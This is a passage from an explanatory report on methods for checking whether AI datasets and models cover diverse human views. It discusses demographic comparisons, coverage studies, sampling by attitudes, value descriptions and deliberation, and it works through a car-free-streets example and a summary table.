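The method also misses views that no participant holds. If 1% of people hold a view, a random sample of 60 participants has a 55% chance of including no one who holds it. So a coverage study still needs diverse recruitment.

Research on coverage has rarely examined differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose views define success. Only four of these studied Overton pluralism, and all four treated the population as a whole. None compared how often models cover the views of Black people and white people, for example. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have the demographic data to attempt that comparison.

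They also tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could replace the human raters by predicting participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores. This figure is misleading because each test replaced the human ratings of only one model, so the other seven scores still came from people. Across all eight models, the human and predicted scores printed in the paper have a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranks seventh with human ratings and first with Gemini's predictions. Developers shouldn't rely on this method to decide whose views a dataset covers.

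Other researchers take views from what people have already written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) splits the comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checks how many of these a model's answer covers. The commenters were arguing about things they cared about, without a researcher's prompt. But a reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to acknowledge the demographic skew and treat their results as specific to the platform.

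High coverage of individual topics or values can hide poor coverage of the views that combine them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), the best model's reviews touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but coverage was considerably lower for perspectives, which combine several topics. Datasets that list values one at a time could have the same problem. A dataset might include clean air and access for disabled people but omit the view that streets should be car-free only if disabled drivers are exempt.

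Developers also need to know which views are missing, and they can't tell that from a percentage. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing studies of Overton pluralism for not discussing which topics the models leave out. Publishing lists of the missing views would let developers add them.

### How a dataset can pass one check and fail the other

Suppose a developer asks a religious minority and everyone else whether they agree with the three items about car-free streets. Each group accepts 90% of them, and the pool is large enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points. The developer then asks people to write their own views before they see the list, and finds five considerations. Three are already on the list, and the other two are access for people who can't walk far and a claim that the minority's annual procession should have priority over other uses of the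 street. The dataset passes the demographic check but covers only 3/5, or 60%, of the considerations.

The demographic check couldn't detect that an item about access was missing. People who can't walk far may be equally common in both religious groups, and they also like clean air. Comparing disabled and non-disabled annotators might not have revealed the gap either, since both could accept all three original items.

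Suppose the developer adds the two missing items, which raises coverage to 100%. Agreement with the four secular items averages 90% in both groups, but 80% of the minority agree that the procession should have priority, compared with 35% of everyone else. Average agreement is now 88% in the minority and 79% among everyone else, and this nine-point gap fails the equivalence test even though the dataset is more complete. The developer could pass the test again by deleting the procession item, but that would make the dataset less pluralistic.

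Real datasets can show similar mismatches. ValuePrism's demographic groups had similar average agreement rates, but annotators reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. Demographic groups also gave mostly similar answers to the everyday dilemmas in STAR, but Taubenfeld and colleagues had raters choose one of two actions or "neutral", so the answers don't show whether anyone would have preferred a third action. The Reddit threads are closer to the opposite case, since they contain many views from a demographically unbalanced group.

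### Attitudes, written values and deliberation

Developers can recruit people for their attitudes or interests instead of their demographics. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) recruited 57 people interested in the subject (30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers) to annotate YouTube comments about celebrities whom people were trying to "cancel", or publicly shun, and recorded the annotators' moral profiles. The pool was not demographically balanced. Recruiting activists is close to what Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend, but a pool of interested people leaves out those who find the subject tiresome.

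Sampling by attitude also requires developers to know which attitudes matter. For car-free streets, they might balance supporters and opponents of driving but never think to ask about mobility. Many developers don't record attitudes. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* found that the makers of argument datasets rarely asked for annotators' political views, although these could easily affect how convincing an argument seems. Zhang and colleagues did record political orientation for Community Alignment, but they balanced its subsets only by age, gender and ethnicity.

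Written descriptions of people's values can show differences that demographics miss. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, combining the two generally predicted ratings best, so developers have reason to collect both. But those descriptions were inferred from people's earlier ratings, so they can only reflect values that affected those ratings. Someone's ratings of online insults, for example, would reveal little about how she weighs clean air against access. Asking people to describe their own values avoids this problem, but they may describe the values they would like to have.

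Deliberation can reveal considerations that people recognise only after hearing from others. A shopkeeper worried about lost trade may not think of disabled customers until one of them speaks, and may then suggest an exemption that neither had considered. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that developers can't get these benefits by adding more isolated annotators or by combining their answers more cleverly. They also warn that many participatory projects still steer people towards consensus, which can remove the dissent that made discussion worthwhile. Discussion also takes time and can cause friction. A quicker option is to show annotators a dissenting reason and ask whether it changes their answer. Developers should record answers before and after, so they can see who changed their minds.

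| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing acceptance across demographic groups | Items that a recorded group accepts less often | Absent values, and differences within groups |
| Coverage of views that people supply | Views that the dataset leaves out | Views whose holders did not take part |
| Sampling by attitudes or values | Disagreement between people with similar demographics | Attitudes that nobody thought to ask about |
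| Written value descriptions | Values that may explain a person's answers | Values that the person never had occasion to express |
| Deliberation with affected communities | Reasons, and views that people form in discussion | Views of people who stay silent or give way |
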